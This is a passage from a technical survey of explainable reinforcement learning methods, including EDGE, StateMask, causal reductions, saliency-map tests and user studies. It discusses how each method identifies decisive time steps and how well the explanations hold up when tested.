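In later work, *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains an agent to divide its state into causal components, each linked to a different part of the reward. It reports that these components are more expressive and diverse than saliency maps. The method changes how the agent learns, so it can't explain an already trained policy, and its results don't carry over to scores that can explain one.

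*XRL-Bench* (2024) compared associational methods on how faithfully they reflect the policy. Methods based on gradients, including integrated gradients and two variants of SHAP, did better than those based on perturbations, such as perturbation saliency and the method of Puri and colleagues. If that holds more widely, Wang and colleagues compared their method with one from the weaker group. The benchmark's scores are somewhat inflated for every method, because it ranks features both with and without their signs and keeps the better result.

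*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test of an explanation, which removes the features that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the agent performs much worse. This test would not show whether the causal scores are correct, because altering one input at a time favours scores that measure direct effects. If the car's distance travelled were replaced with a constant, the car would drive exactly as before, since the policy doesn't use that number, and the test would count the causal score of 0.502 as a mistake. Rainfall couldn't be tested this way at all, because the policy has no rainfall input to remove. Testing a total effect means changing the car's position or the weather in the simulator and letting everything that depends on it change too.

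When a fitted equation stands in for the policy, researchers can easily check it with existing tools by measuring how often the two choose the same action. *ReShap* (2026) uses this measure for its own simplified copies of policies in Lunar Lander and other environments. Low agreement would be enough to reject any scores computed from a copy, though a copy could agree often with the policy and still rely on different features.

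## Measuring which time steps decide the outcome

Temporal importance measures how much an earlier state or action changed a later action. But someone who asks which moment of a game mattered usually means the moment that decided the result, so another group of methods scores each time step by its effect on the final reward.

The two kinds of score can rank the same steps in opposite orders. Take the boat from earlier, which steers back towards its course with A = −0.5 × S. Suppose it passes some rocks at step 2, where it loses 10 points if it is more than 1 off course, and is in open water after that. At step 1 it is 1.6 off course, so the policy steers by −0.8 and the boat passes the rocks safely, 0.8 off course. The table shows what happens if we raise one action by 1 and let the policy respond as usual.

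| Action raised | Change in the action at step 5 | Change in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | −0.0625 | −10 |
| Step 2 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Step 3 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Step 4 | −0.5 | 0 |

Step 1 has the smallest effect on the steering at step 5, but it is the only one of the four steps that affects the reward.

### Predicting the reward from recorded games

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE* (2021), look for decisive steps using only recorded episodes, meaning complete runs from start to finish. They don't need access to the policy or its Q-values. Their method, also called EDGE, fits a model that predicts each episode's final reward, in three stages:

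1. A recurrent network reads the states and actions in order and turns each step into a short list of numbers.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that expects similar inputs to have similar outputs, turns each list into a single number. It takes account of similarities between steps and between whole episodes.
3. A linear model multiplies the number for each step by a weight and adds up the results to predict the reward, or the chance of winning.

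The weights serve as the importance scores. In the main version they are the same for every episode, so the method produces one ranking of step numbers, such as step 120, for all episodes. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues add the steps that are closely related to the top-ranked ones under the Gaussian process. They also tried weights that vary between episodes, but these reflected the agent's behaviour slightly less well in their tests.

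According to the supplement to *EDGE*, the team trained the model on 21,500 episodes of Pong and more than 31,000 episodes each of two simulated robot contests. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and in Kick-And-Defend, a kicker tries to score against a goalkeeper. The model identified the winner in over 99% of test episodes in all three games.

Accurate prediction doesn't make the weights causal, because nobody changes anything in the game. In the boat's records, the position at step 4 is always a quarter of the position at the rocks. So a model could predict the 10-point loss perfectly from step 4 and give that step all the weight, even though nothing the boat does then can affect the loss. The recurrent network's memory makes the weights even harder to interpret, because the number for a late step can contain information about all the earlier steps.

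Guo and colleagues describe what their model learns as "associations". In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlights the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball and the loss becomes obvious. But the mistake that left the paddle out of position may have come earlier.

Later methods of this kind have the same limitation. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) trains a network to predict the reward from a video of the episode, then masks parts of the video to find which states affect the prediction. Masking a frame intervenes on the predictor, so it shows which frames the predictor relies on, but not how the episode would have gone if the agent had acted differently. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* groups this method and EDGE under explanations from offline trajectories, separate from methods that interact with the environment.

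### Finding the steps where random actions do no harm

The second group includes a method by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask* (a different group from the one that discussed ice cream sales and drownings). They train a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to leave the agent alone or replace its action with a random one. The mask has to keep the agent's expected reward the same:

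minimize |η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected total reward. A step is important if the mask is likely to leave it alone. In Pong, the agent can move at random for a while after returning the ball, but not when the ball is about to reach its paddle. For the boat, a well-trained mask would leave step 1 alone and could override steps 2, 3 and 4.

The absolute value in the objective matters for agents that make mistakes. If the mask were trained only to maximize the reward, it would override the agent's worst decisions, since a random action might do better. Those steps would look unimportant even though they lose games. Cheng and colleagues tried this alternative on poorly trained agents and found that its explanations were less faithful.

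The absolute value also makes training harder, because the masked agent's reward can swing back and forth around the target. The gap can't grow if each update satisfies

old reward ≤ new reward ≤ 2 × target − old reward

For example, if the original agent earns 10 and the masked agent earns 7, the masked agent should earn between 7 and 13 after the next update. Cheng and colleagues prove that an update keeps the reward in this range if it strictly limits how much the mask changes. Their program uses a looser limit that is easier to compute, so the proof doesn't fully cover it, but the gap between the two agents' rewards shrank during training in their experiments.

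A mask that never overrides the agent would also keep the reward the same, so the objective includes a bonus for overriding. But Cheng and colleagues set the weight of this bonus to zero in five of their ten games. In those games, the objective doesn't reward overriding a harmless step, so a step may have a high importance score only because training left the score near its starting value. They varied the weight in two games, Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, and found that it made little difference to the explanations.

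On average, the masked agent's reward differed from the original agent's by 5.17%. The difference was almost zero in CartPole and as high as 14.98% in the card game DouDizhu. Some of the explanations are informative because they identify critical steps before the end of the game. In a StarCraft II match that the agent won with an early attack, the mask marked the opening steps, when the agent was producing its first units and buildings, as critical. It marked the last steps as unimportant because the enemy army was already gone and the agent's units would have destroyed the remaining buildings without further orders.

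Cheng and colleagues note that the method can miss steps whose effects cancel out. Suppose an agent's good move at one step earns 5 points more than a random move would, and its bad move at another step earns 5 points less. Replacing both with random moves leaves the total unchanged, so the mask can mark both steps as unimportant.

*RICE* (2024) trains the mask more simply, using PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with an extra reward for each override. It then retrains the agent from a mixture of starting points that includes the critical states. Cheng and colleagues had already retrained agents from critical steps, but the win rate rose by less than 3 percentage points in each of the four games in their main results.

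### What the early tests found

Guo and colleagues tested whether the highlighted steps really matter by interfering with the game. Their fidelity test takes the highest-ranked steps of an episode and finds the longest unbroken run among them. It replays the recorded actions up to that run, uses random actions during it, and then lets the policy finish the game. The score is

log(length of run / length of episode) − log(change in reward / largest possible change)

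A lower score is better, though Cheng and colleagues reverse the sign. If random actions during 10 steps out of 200 turn a win into a loss, the score is −3.0. If 20 steps are needed, the score is −2.3. Only the longest run counts, so the test can miss decisive steps scattered through a game.

EDGE had the best fidelity scores in the paper that introduced it, but StateMask beat it in all ten games two years later. The fidelity test suits StateMask particularly well because the test replaces actions with random ones, as StateMask does in training, while EDGE learns only from games in which no actions are replaced.

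Both teams also used their explanations to attack the agent, by forcing it to act at random at the steps ranked most important. Guo and colleagues chose the steps that were most often critical in 2,000 wins and disrupted them in 500 new games. The table shows the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points. The EDGE figures are for attacks on 20 steps in games of up to 200, and the StateMask figures are for attacks on 10% of steps.

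| Game | EDGE, in its own paper | EDGE, in the StateMask paper | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −64.0 | −63.0 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −29.3 | −2.6 | −35.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −33.4 | −10.5 | −28.4 |

The two papers agree about EDGE in Pong but not in the robot contests. Part of the reason may be that many episodes were shorter than 200 steps, so 20 steps would be more than 10% of each one. In the StateMask paper, attacking 20% of steps raises EDGE's figure for Kick-And-Defend to −28.5, close to the original result. But in You-Shall-Not-Pass, EDGE reaches only −11.7 even when the attack covers 30% of steps, so it is unclear how much of StateMask's lead in that game comes from its method and how much from the way its team ran EDGE.

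EDGE's lead over earlier methods was also uncertain. Guo and colleagues compared it with four other methods that predict the reward, repeating each attack three times. When 30 steps were attacked, EDGE was clearly better than all four in Pong (p < 0.01). At the 5% level, it was significantly better than only one in You-Shall-Not-Pass and two in Kick-And-Defend.

StateMask's advantage was largest when the attack covered few steps. In the board game Breakthrough, attacking the 10% of steps that StateMask selected lowered the win rate by 88.7 points, compared with 18.9 for the next-best method. When the attack covered 30% of steps, several methods reduced the agent to almost the same level in the robot contests and StarCraft II, so the choice of steps hardly mattered.

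One of the weaker competing methods in these tests ranks steps by the agent's estimate of future reward. In Pong, attacking 10% of steps chosen this way lowered the win rate by only 0.4 points. This is unsurprising, since an agent can expect a high reward when it has almost won, and its actions may no longer matter by then.

### Switching to another policy

Random actions are an extreme alternative, and they make almost any delicate step look important. One can instead switch to a baseline policy, such as an older version of the agent or a simple rule, and measure how much reward is lost. If the baseline takes over at state s and plays to the end, the loss is

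V^π(s) − V^b(s)

where V^π(s) is the expected future reward under the policy and V^b(s) is the expected future reward under the baseline.

Switching permanently can give a different answer from switching for a single step. Suppose another boat is 1.8 off course at step 0, two steps before the rocks. The policy reduces this to 0.9 and then 0.45, while the baseline doesn't steer.

| When the baseline takes over | Distance off course at the rocks | Lost reward |
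|---|---|---|
| Step 0 only | 0.9 | 0 |
| Step 1 only | 0.9 | 0 |
| Step 0 onwards | 1.8 | 10 |
| Step 1 onwards | 0.9 | 0 |

The boat needs only one of the two corrections, so changing one step at a time gives both steps a score of zero. The same problem arises with the two knights that guard the same bishop. Switching permanently shows that the boat needs to steer at some point before the rocks, but it assigns the whole loss to step 0. A mask that could stop the boat from steering would have to leave one of the two steps alone, and the choice of step would be arbitrary because either correction is enough.

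The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline policy steers slightly less, with A = −0.4 × S, switching to it at any step makes the outcome no worse, because it also keeps the boat clear of the rocks. This correctly answers "Why use this policy instead of that one?", but it doesn't mean that steering is unimportant.

*Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) also considers what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action at a given step. It requires the environment's transition function, but it can score a step by its effect on any property of the outcome that the user specifies, not just the reward.

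### Resampling one action

Another way to avoid an arbitrary alternative is to use the actions that the policy itself might have taken. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, do this for language models that answer questions by searching the web. At each step, the model writes a search query, opens a page, summarizes what it has found or gives its final answer. The criticality of a state is the standard deviation of the final reward when only the action in that state varies:

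C(s) = std of R(s, a′), with a′ drawn from the policy

To calculate it, they return to the state, sample several actions, and complete the task from each one. After the sampled action, they always take the model's most likely next word, so that randomness in later steps doesn't add to the spread.

Shen and colleagues measured this in 294 states from 70 questions. In over half of the states, resampling the action had almost no effect on the reward. In about 10%, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the maximum is 0.5, and a value above 0.4 means that the model succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time when its action is resampled. This method tests each step on its own, so two steps that can each make up for the other would both score near zero, as with the second boat.

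Criticality depends on how much the policy's actions vary. The boat's policy always takes the same action in the same state, so every step has a criticality of zero, including step 1, where a different action would have lost 10 points. More generally, a dangerous moment scores zero if the agent reliably makes the right choice there. This suits Shen and colleagues' purpose of deciding where further training could help, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which decisions kept the boat safe.

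Completing the task many times from every state takes a lot of computation, so the training method instead uses entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible actions. Entropy was higher in critical states (p = 0.002), but it is a rough guide: the reported effect size means that a critical state has higher entropy than a non-critical one in about 71% of pairs. Even so, training that concentrated on high-entropy states gave better accuracy than GRPO, a standard algorithm, while updating the model on 72% fewer actions.

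### Adding a small shift to every action

*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, looks for patterns across many episodes instead of scoring the steps of one. At every step, the program adds a small random number to the policy's action before executing it:

executed action = policy's action + shift

The shifts come from a normal distribution with mean zero. A shift differs from an intervention such as do(A = 2) because the action still depends on what the policy chose. The policy responds to later states as usual.

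An episode may contain hundreds of steps, so a list of the effects of all these shifts would be hard to read. Kekić and colleagues therefore learn a much simpler causal model with only two variables, the total reward Y and a summary cause Z:

Y = α × Z + noise

They learn two functions to connect this model to the environment. The first, τ, calculates Z from the states and actions of an episode. The second, ω, converts the shifts in an episode into a single shift of Z. They call the method nonlinear targeted causal reduction because it reduces a complex causal model to one that explains a chosen target, here the reward.

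The two functions should satisfy interventional consistency, which means that two ways of obtaining the distribution of Z and Y give the same result for any set of shifts. The first is to run the environment with the shifts and calculate Z and Y from the resulting episodes. The second is to convert the shifts with ω, apply the result to Z in the simple model, and use the model to predict Z and Y. Training minimizes the average difference between the two distributions.

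To see what ω tells us, suppose the boat's reward is simply its position at step 3. The policy halves the effect of a shift at step 1 before step 3, but it doesn't have time to correct a shift at step 2. The right function is therefore

ω = 0.5 × shift at step 1 + 1 × shift at step 2

If ω gave both shifts a weight of 1, the simple model would predict that raising the first action by 1 raises the reward by 1. In the environment, the reward would rise by only 0.5, so training would correct the weight.

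Kekić and colleagues extended an earlier version of the method, which required τ and ω to be linear, to nonlinear functions. They add a penalty that keeps the summary Z close to a normal distribution, because nonlinear functions can give it a strange one. To make the result readable, they build τ as a sum of separate curves, one for each feature at each time step. Each feature can then be shown on a map, with time on one axis and the feature's value on the other, that shows where it raises or lowers Z. Because τ is a sum, it can't directly represent combinations, such as an arm position that is good only when the ball is high.

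#### When the summary is unique

A flexible function might offer several equally good explanations of the same reward. Kekić and colleagues prove that this can't happen if an exact summary exists, meaning one that is consistent for every possible shift of every state and action, and if three conditions hold:

- Noise and shifts simply add to the states and actions, and noise adds to the rewards. The noise in the rewards is independent of the rest.
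- The noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero. A normal distribution satisfies this, but noise spread evenly over a fixed range does not.
- Z has some effect on Y, so α is not zero.

The summary is then unique, apart from multiplying Z by a constant or adding one to it.

A second result shows that exact summaries exist for some nonlinear models. But in those models, the noise is normally distributed, and the states and actions can affect the rewards only linearly, through their noise and shifts. In most control problems, the reward depends nonlinearly on the states themselves. Kekić and colleagues use this class of models mainly to check their program, which found the known solution for ten randomly generated models, each with nine state and action variables and one reward.

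The uniqueness result doesn't strictly apply to Kekić and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments. The proof requires an exact summary for shifts in both states and actions, but the experiments shift only the actions. The simulated pendulum also moves without noise after its random start. The findings from these experiments therefore depend on the checks the researchers made afterwards.

#### A pendulum that prefers one side

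In the pendulum task, the agent applies a limited torque to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. Kekić and colleagues examined two trained policies. For policy A, the summary separated episodes by where the pendulum started. Rewards were higher when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung anticlockwise. The task is symmetrical, so the policy had learned to handle one side better than the other. A direct comparison of average rewards confirmed this.

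The shifts didn't change the starting position, but the simulator chooses it at random, so comparing the two groups works like an experiment. The comparison shows that the starting side affects the reward, but not what the policy does wrong on the weaker side.

For policy B, the function ω showed that a more negative torque would increase the reward, especially towards the end of the episode. In recordings, the policy often failed to hold the pendulum upright and let it tip over in the positive direction, then pushed it through a full turn to bring it back up. A little more negative torque at the top would have prevented the fall. This result is more useful than a ranking of time steps because it also shows in which direction the actions should change.

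#### A robot that swings too early

The second task was a simulation of a table tennis robot whose arm has four joints and eight muscles. The policy changes the air pressure in the muscles to return balls to a target on the other side of the table. The summary gave high values to episodes where the arm swung back before the ball arrived and then forward to meet it, and low values to those where it swung forward too early. It also indicated that balls were harder to return if they travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. A plot of 400 missed balls supported this, since most passed above the racket or on its outer side.

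The finding about timing is harder to interpret than the pendulum results. The policy moves the arm in response to the ball, so a difficult ball might cause both an early swing and a miss. The map for the arm alone doesn't rule this out. Delaying the swing on the same balls and counting the misses would test it directly.

Small shifts, like any small perturbation size δ, can miss a step's importance when only a larger change would alter the outcome. The first boat passes the rocks 0.8 off course, and it would need a shift of more than 0.2 at step 1 to lose points. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.05, one that large occurs about once in 30,000 runs. The method would find the danger only from episodes where the boat came closer to losing points. Random actions, as in StateMask, would reveal it much sooner.

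### What each method requires

| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| EDGE | Nothing | Tens of thousands of recorded episodes |
| StateMask | Actions at many steps, replaced with random ones | A simulator and a policy that one can query |
| Policy switching | Every action from a chosen state onwards | A baseline policy and a way to restart from that state |
| Criticality | The action in one state | A policy that varies its actions, and several completed runs from each state |
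| Nonlinear causal reduction | Every action, by a small amount | Many episodes in a system that tolerates small errors |

None of these methods needs a causal graph. The four that intervene get their causal information by running the environment, so they don't have to establish which feature causes which. The chained model that Wang and colleagues use does need a graph, but it can work from existing records when intervening in the system isn't allowed.

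The number of environment steps needed varies widely. StateMask needed 800 training steps in CartPole and 80 million in StarCraft II. Random actions are also unacceptable in a real car or hospital ward. Cheng and colleagues reply that developers usually have a simulator for such settings, because they need one to train the agent. The scores then describe what decides the outcome in the simulator. Small shifts are the easiest of these interventions to imagine on real equipment, but they suit continuous actions such as torque. For discrete actions, Kekić and colleagues suggest shifting the numbers the policy uses to calculate its action probabilities.

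Finding the decisive step also doesn't explain why the policy acted as it did there. StateMask can show that the boat's steering at step 1 mattered, but not which feature of the state the policy responded to. An engineer could use an outcome-based method to choose the step, then score the features of the state at that step.

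## Testing explanations by changing the game and by asking people

A heat map or importance vector can look sensible and still be wrong. Researchers mainly check explanations by changing the game to see whether the agent behaves as the explanation implies, or by giving the explanation to people to see whether it helps them understand the agent. Most of the checks below test saliency maps or explanations in words, so they provide only indirect evidence about causal importance scores.

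### What researchers conclude from saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues first searched 90 papers to see how other researchers used saliency maps, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. In every claim, the researchers took the highlighted area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only 3 claims came with a further experiment. In one of these, the maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized positions, so the researchers put an extra pellet beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves.

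Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show this to be false. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a fixed form, in which a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a representation, which results in a behaviour. A popular claim about Breakout becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel through the wall, which results in it hitting the ball towards the tunnel".

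### Moving bricks, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested claims of this kind using Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games whose variables an experimenter can set directly. They changed the game state, rendered the new frame, and computed gradient, blur and object saliency for a trained agent.

The usual saliency method only distorts the pixels, whereas moving the whole Breakout wall sideways with its tunnel intact is a semantics-preserving intervention, as defined earlier. Whether a change counts as one depends on the claim being tested. If the claim were about the tunnel's distance from the ball, the same move would be a "fat-hand" intervention, a term from research on causal models for a change that unintentionally alters other relevant things.

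If the Breakout agent has a general skill of aiming at tunnels, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. But its saliency weakened when the researchers moved the wall left and strengthened when they moved it right. The paddle was on the right, which could have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The pattern still wasn't symmetrical. Saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence, which is evidence against a general tunnel-aiming skill. The maps could still be right, because a network that treats the two sides differently should produce different maps for them.

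The second experiment used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues changed this score in four ways, followed the game for 1,000 steps, and averaged over 50 samples. They then correlated the changes in reward and in the score's saliency, relative to the original run.

| Displayed score | Object saliency | Blur saliency | Gradient saliency |
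|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original course. The object-saliency correlations are weak. The paper describes all but one of them as insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values match what 1,000 independent measurements would give. Successive steps of a game aren't independent, so the p-values are probably too small.

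The saliency maps had highlighted the score, and changing the score did change how the agent played, so the maps correctly indicated that the policy depended on the score, but they couldn't show how. If an agent uses the score to look up its next move, a false score makes it play badly, but its sensitivity to the score can stay the same. A weak correlation between saliency and reward is a good reason not to infer a strategy from a map, but it doesn't determine whether the map measures sensitivity accurately.

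The third experiment tested the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach. Over 1,000 recorded frames, the slopes relating object saliency to distance were between −0.008 and 0.004 for the five enemies. Atrey and colleagues then moved enemies nearer and farther away. The resulting slopes were between −0.033 and 0.013, and none differed significantly from zero.

The results for the blur maps are less clear than the paper suggests. Its main text reports no correlation between an enemy's distance and its salience, but the appendix shows that all five enemies were more salient when closer in the recorded frames, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the team moved the enemies, the correlation was significant only for the first one (−0.13, p = 0.01), which was salient more often than the others and so provided more data. For the other four, something else in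 the game may have produced the correlations in the recorded frames, or the samples may have been too small to show an effect when the team moved them.

### Would a causal score have done better?

Atrey and colleagues did not test any causal importance score, so the problems they found with saliency aren't evidence that causal scores work better. A causal score would probably have had the same problem in the Amidar experiment. Nothing else on the screen depends on the displayed game score, so its direct and total effects on the current action are equal. A causal method and a perturbation method measuring the same output would therefore have given the game score equal importance, and the causal method would have revealed no more about how the agent used it.

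For Breakout, a causal model with the wall, ball and paddle as variables would avoid images that the game could never show. But each of its scores would still apply to only one action in one state. Concluding from them that the agent aims at tunnels would require the same further step and experiment.

The study does support one part of Wang and colleagues' approach. Its experiments change the game state, and the picture changes as a result. A total effect describes this kind of change, so the same experiments could test a causal score directly.

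### Benchmarks that hide part of the picture

Each claim about tunnels needs its own experiment, whereas benchmarks apply one automatic measure to many saliency maps. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five perturbation methods on agents trained with DQN in four Atari games. The methods included the blur score of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, and occlusion, which covers patches of the screen with a solid colour.

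Huber and colleagues' first measure was a sanity check in which they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot when this happens. Most maps did, but the blur maps changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer has the most influence on the choice of action. The blur score adds up changes across all actions. When they measured only the change for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of the blur score.

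The second measure was an insertion test. It starts with a fully hidden screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the input, starting with the most salient. If the map is right, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. The score is the area under the curve of the network's output as pixels are uncovered. Huber and colleagues used two outputs, the Q-value and the advantage, which is how much an action's value exceeds the state's overall value. They tested hiding the pixels with black and with random noise.

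The table shows the results for the advantage, averaged over 1,000 states per game. Higher is better.

| Game | SARFA, black | Random map, black | SARFA, noise | Random map, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SARFA maps made by covering parts of the screen with black did better than random maps in every game when the insertion test also used black, but worse in every game when it used noise. SARFA maps made by blurring did well in the noise test in three games, but only about as well as random maps in the black test. The insertion test therefore partly measures whether the explanation and the test alter the picture in similar ways.

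Huber and colleagues left out the more common deletion test, which hides the most salient pixels first, because they thought it was too similar to how perturbation methods produce their maps. Their results suggest that the insertion test doesn't fully avoid this problem.

The best method also depended on which output was being explained. SARFA was best for the advantage, while occlusion was among the best for the Q-value. For example, the displayed score is a good guide to how well the game is going, and the other methods regularly highlighted it, but none of the SARFA maps that the team inspected did.

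Later benchmarks still hide features. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) uses insertion and deletion, and fills the hidden pixels with a reference value specific to each environment. *XRL-Bench* extends the tests to policies that receive lists of numbers. It masks the features that an explanation ranks highest, for example by setting them to zero, and checks whether the action stays the same. It also adds small disturbances to the state and measures how stable the explanation is. None of the seven explanation methods it includes for these policies uses a causal model of the features.

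Zero is an awkward replacement value in Lunar Lander, one of the benchmark's environments, because the landing pad is at position zero and an angle of zero means that the spacecraft is upright. Setting the height to zero therefore gives the policy a false height, level with the pad, instead of removing information about height. The other features may still describe a fast fall with neither leg touching the ground.

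### When one feature can replace another

A better replacement value doesn't solve the problem of features that carry the same information, because hiding one of them may change nothing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these tests take the features that an explanation selects as important:

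sufficiency = full score − score with only the selected features

comprehensiveness = full score − score without the selected features

Here "score" means the model's support for its output, such as a probability. A good explanation should have low sufficiency, because the selected features should be enough on their own, and high comprehensiveness, because the model should do worse without them.

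The tests can disagree. Suppose a chess program's confidence in a bishop move rises by 0.8 if at least one of two knights guards the bishop, and by another 0.2 if a certain pawn is on the board. When both knights guard the bishop and the pawn is on the board, the confidence is 1.

| Selected feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One knight | 0.2 | 0 |
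| Pawn | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The knight is the better explanation by sufficiency, but the pawn is better by comprehensiveness, because the second knight still guards the bishop when the first is gone. A deletion test removes features one after another, so its first step would favour the pawn, even though the knights account for most of the program's confidence. Selecting both knights would satisfy both tests, but scoring pieces one at a time gives no basis for selecting them together.

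Shanklin and colleagues argue that every test involves choosing which inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They don't reject the tests, but say these choices should depend on what the explanation is meant to tell its user. Their case study covers notices explaining refused credit, but the argument applies equally well to reinforcement learning policies. For a total effect, the right comparison is with a state that the changed world would produce, and a deletion test doesn't provide one.

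### Explaining an action by its purpose

Even a faithful explanation may not help anyone. Madumal and colleagues tested causal explanations on people in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*. They explain an action by its purpose, using an "action influence model", a structural causal model in which each arrow applies only when the agent takes a particular action. A variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it.

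Madumal and colleagues use a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which the agent has four actions: building supply depots, building barracks, training units and attacking. The state has nine variables. The number of depots and barracks affects the size of the army, but only when the agent trains units. The researchers draw the graph by hand and fit the equations by regression while the agent learns.

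To explain why the agent built supply depots, the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward. More depots allow a larger army, which can destroy more enemy units and buildings. The full chain would be too long in a large graph, so the explanation keeps only the immediate result of the action and the variables that directly affect the reward.

To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program works out the best conditions for building barracks and compares them with the actual state. In this example, those conditions include three supply depots, and the agent has one. The answer is that building depots is more desirable because the agent needs more of them to destroy enemy units and buildings.

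The study had 120 participants, 30 in each of four conditions. They watched five short clips of the game, and all but the group without explanations could ask why the agent did or didn't take an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, so always answering "I don't know" would earn 8 points out of 16.

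| Condition | Mean prediction score |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables, such as "this action is likely to increase that variable" | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal explanation, with lower-level actions added to the graph | 10.20 |
| Abstract causal explanation | 10.90 |

The abstract causal explanation was significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version was not significantly better than either (p = 0.097 and p = 0.316). The abstract and detailed versions did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from this study which is better.

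On five-point scales, participants rated the abstract causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the relevant-variable explanations for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, but not significantly higher for how well they understood the agent. Trust did not differ significantly between the conditions, although the paper's abstract implies an improvement. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may require more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player.

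The prediction scores are good evidence that these explanations helped, but weaker evidence that the causal model was the reason. The causal explanations mentioned the agent's goal, while the relevant-variable explanations mentioned only the effect of one action, so knowing the goal may have been what helped. A fifth group told the goal but not the causal chain could have tested this.

### Do people prefer causal scores?

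Wang and colleagues motivate their method partly by arguing that people prefer causal explanations. The satisfaction ratings in Madumal and colleagues' study offer some support for this, but they don't show that people find numerical importance scores satisfying. Participants in that study saw sentences and diagrams that linked an action to its results, whereas an importance vector contains only numbers that link the state to the action. A person could be satisfied to learn that the agent builds depots to get a larger army and still not understand a score of 0.59 for humidity.

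A direct test would be to show people saliency scores and causal scores for the same action in the same kind of chart, so that any preference would have to come from the numbers or from what the participants were told about them. If people prefer one set of scores only because it fits their own ideas about farming, their preference is not evidence that the scores describe the policy.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason not to rely on preferences. The researchers trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They showed 100 participants an explanation of an agent's behaviour and asked which goal the agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

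| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |

With the expected rewards, participants did better than chance mainly because one goal was easy to identify. Only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had negative rewards, and participants identified it about half the time. With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that participants consistently misread the maps because the features people consider important for a goal differ from those that matter to the network.

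Participants were often overconfident, and their ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy. When they saw a description of the next action, their accuracy fell as their confidence rose. High ratings alone would therefore be weak evidence for causal scores.

A saliency map explains the next action, and the same action can serve several goals, so SARFA's low result doesn't mean that its scores were wrong. The study didn't include causal importance scores, but they also explain a single action, so there is little reason to expect them to do much better at this task.

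### A test with known answers

None of the studies above compares the two kinds of score on an agent whose use of each feature is known in advance. The hint-pixel experiment by Greydanus and colleagues comes close, because they knew what information they had added to the screen. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their saliency maps.

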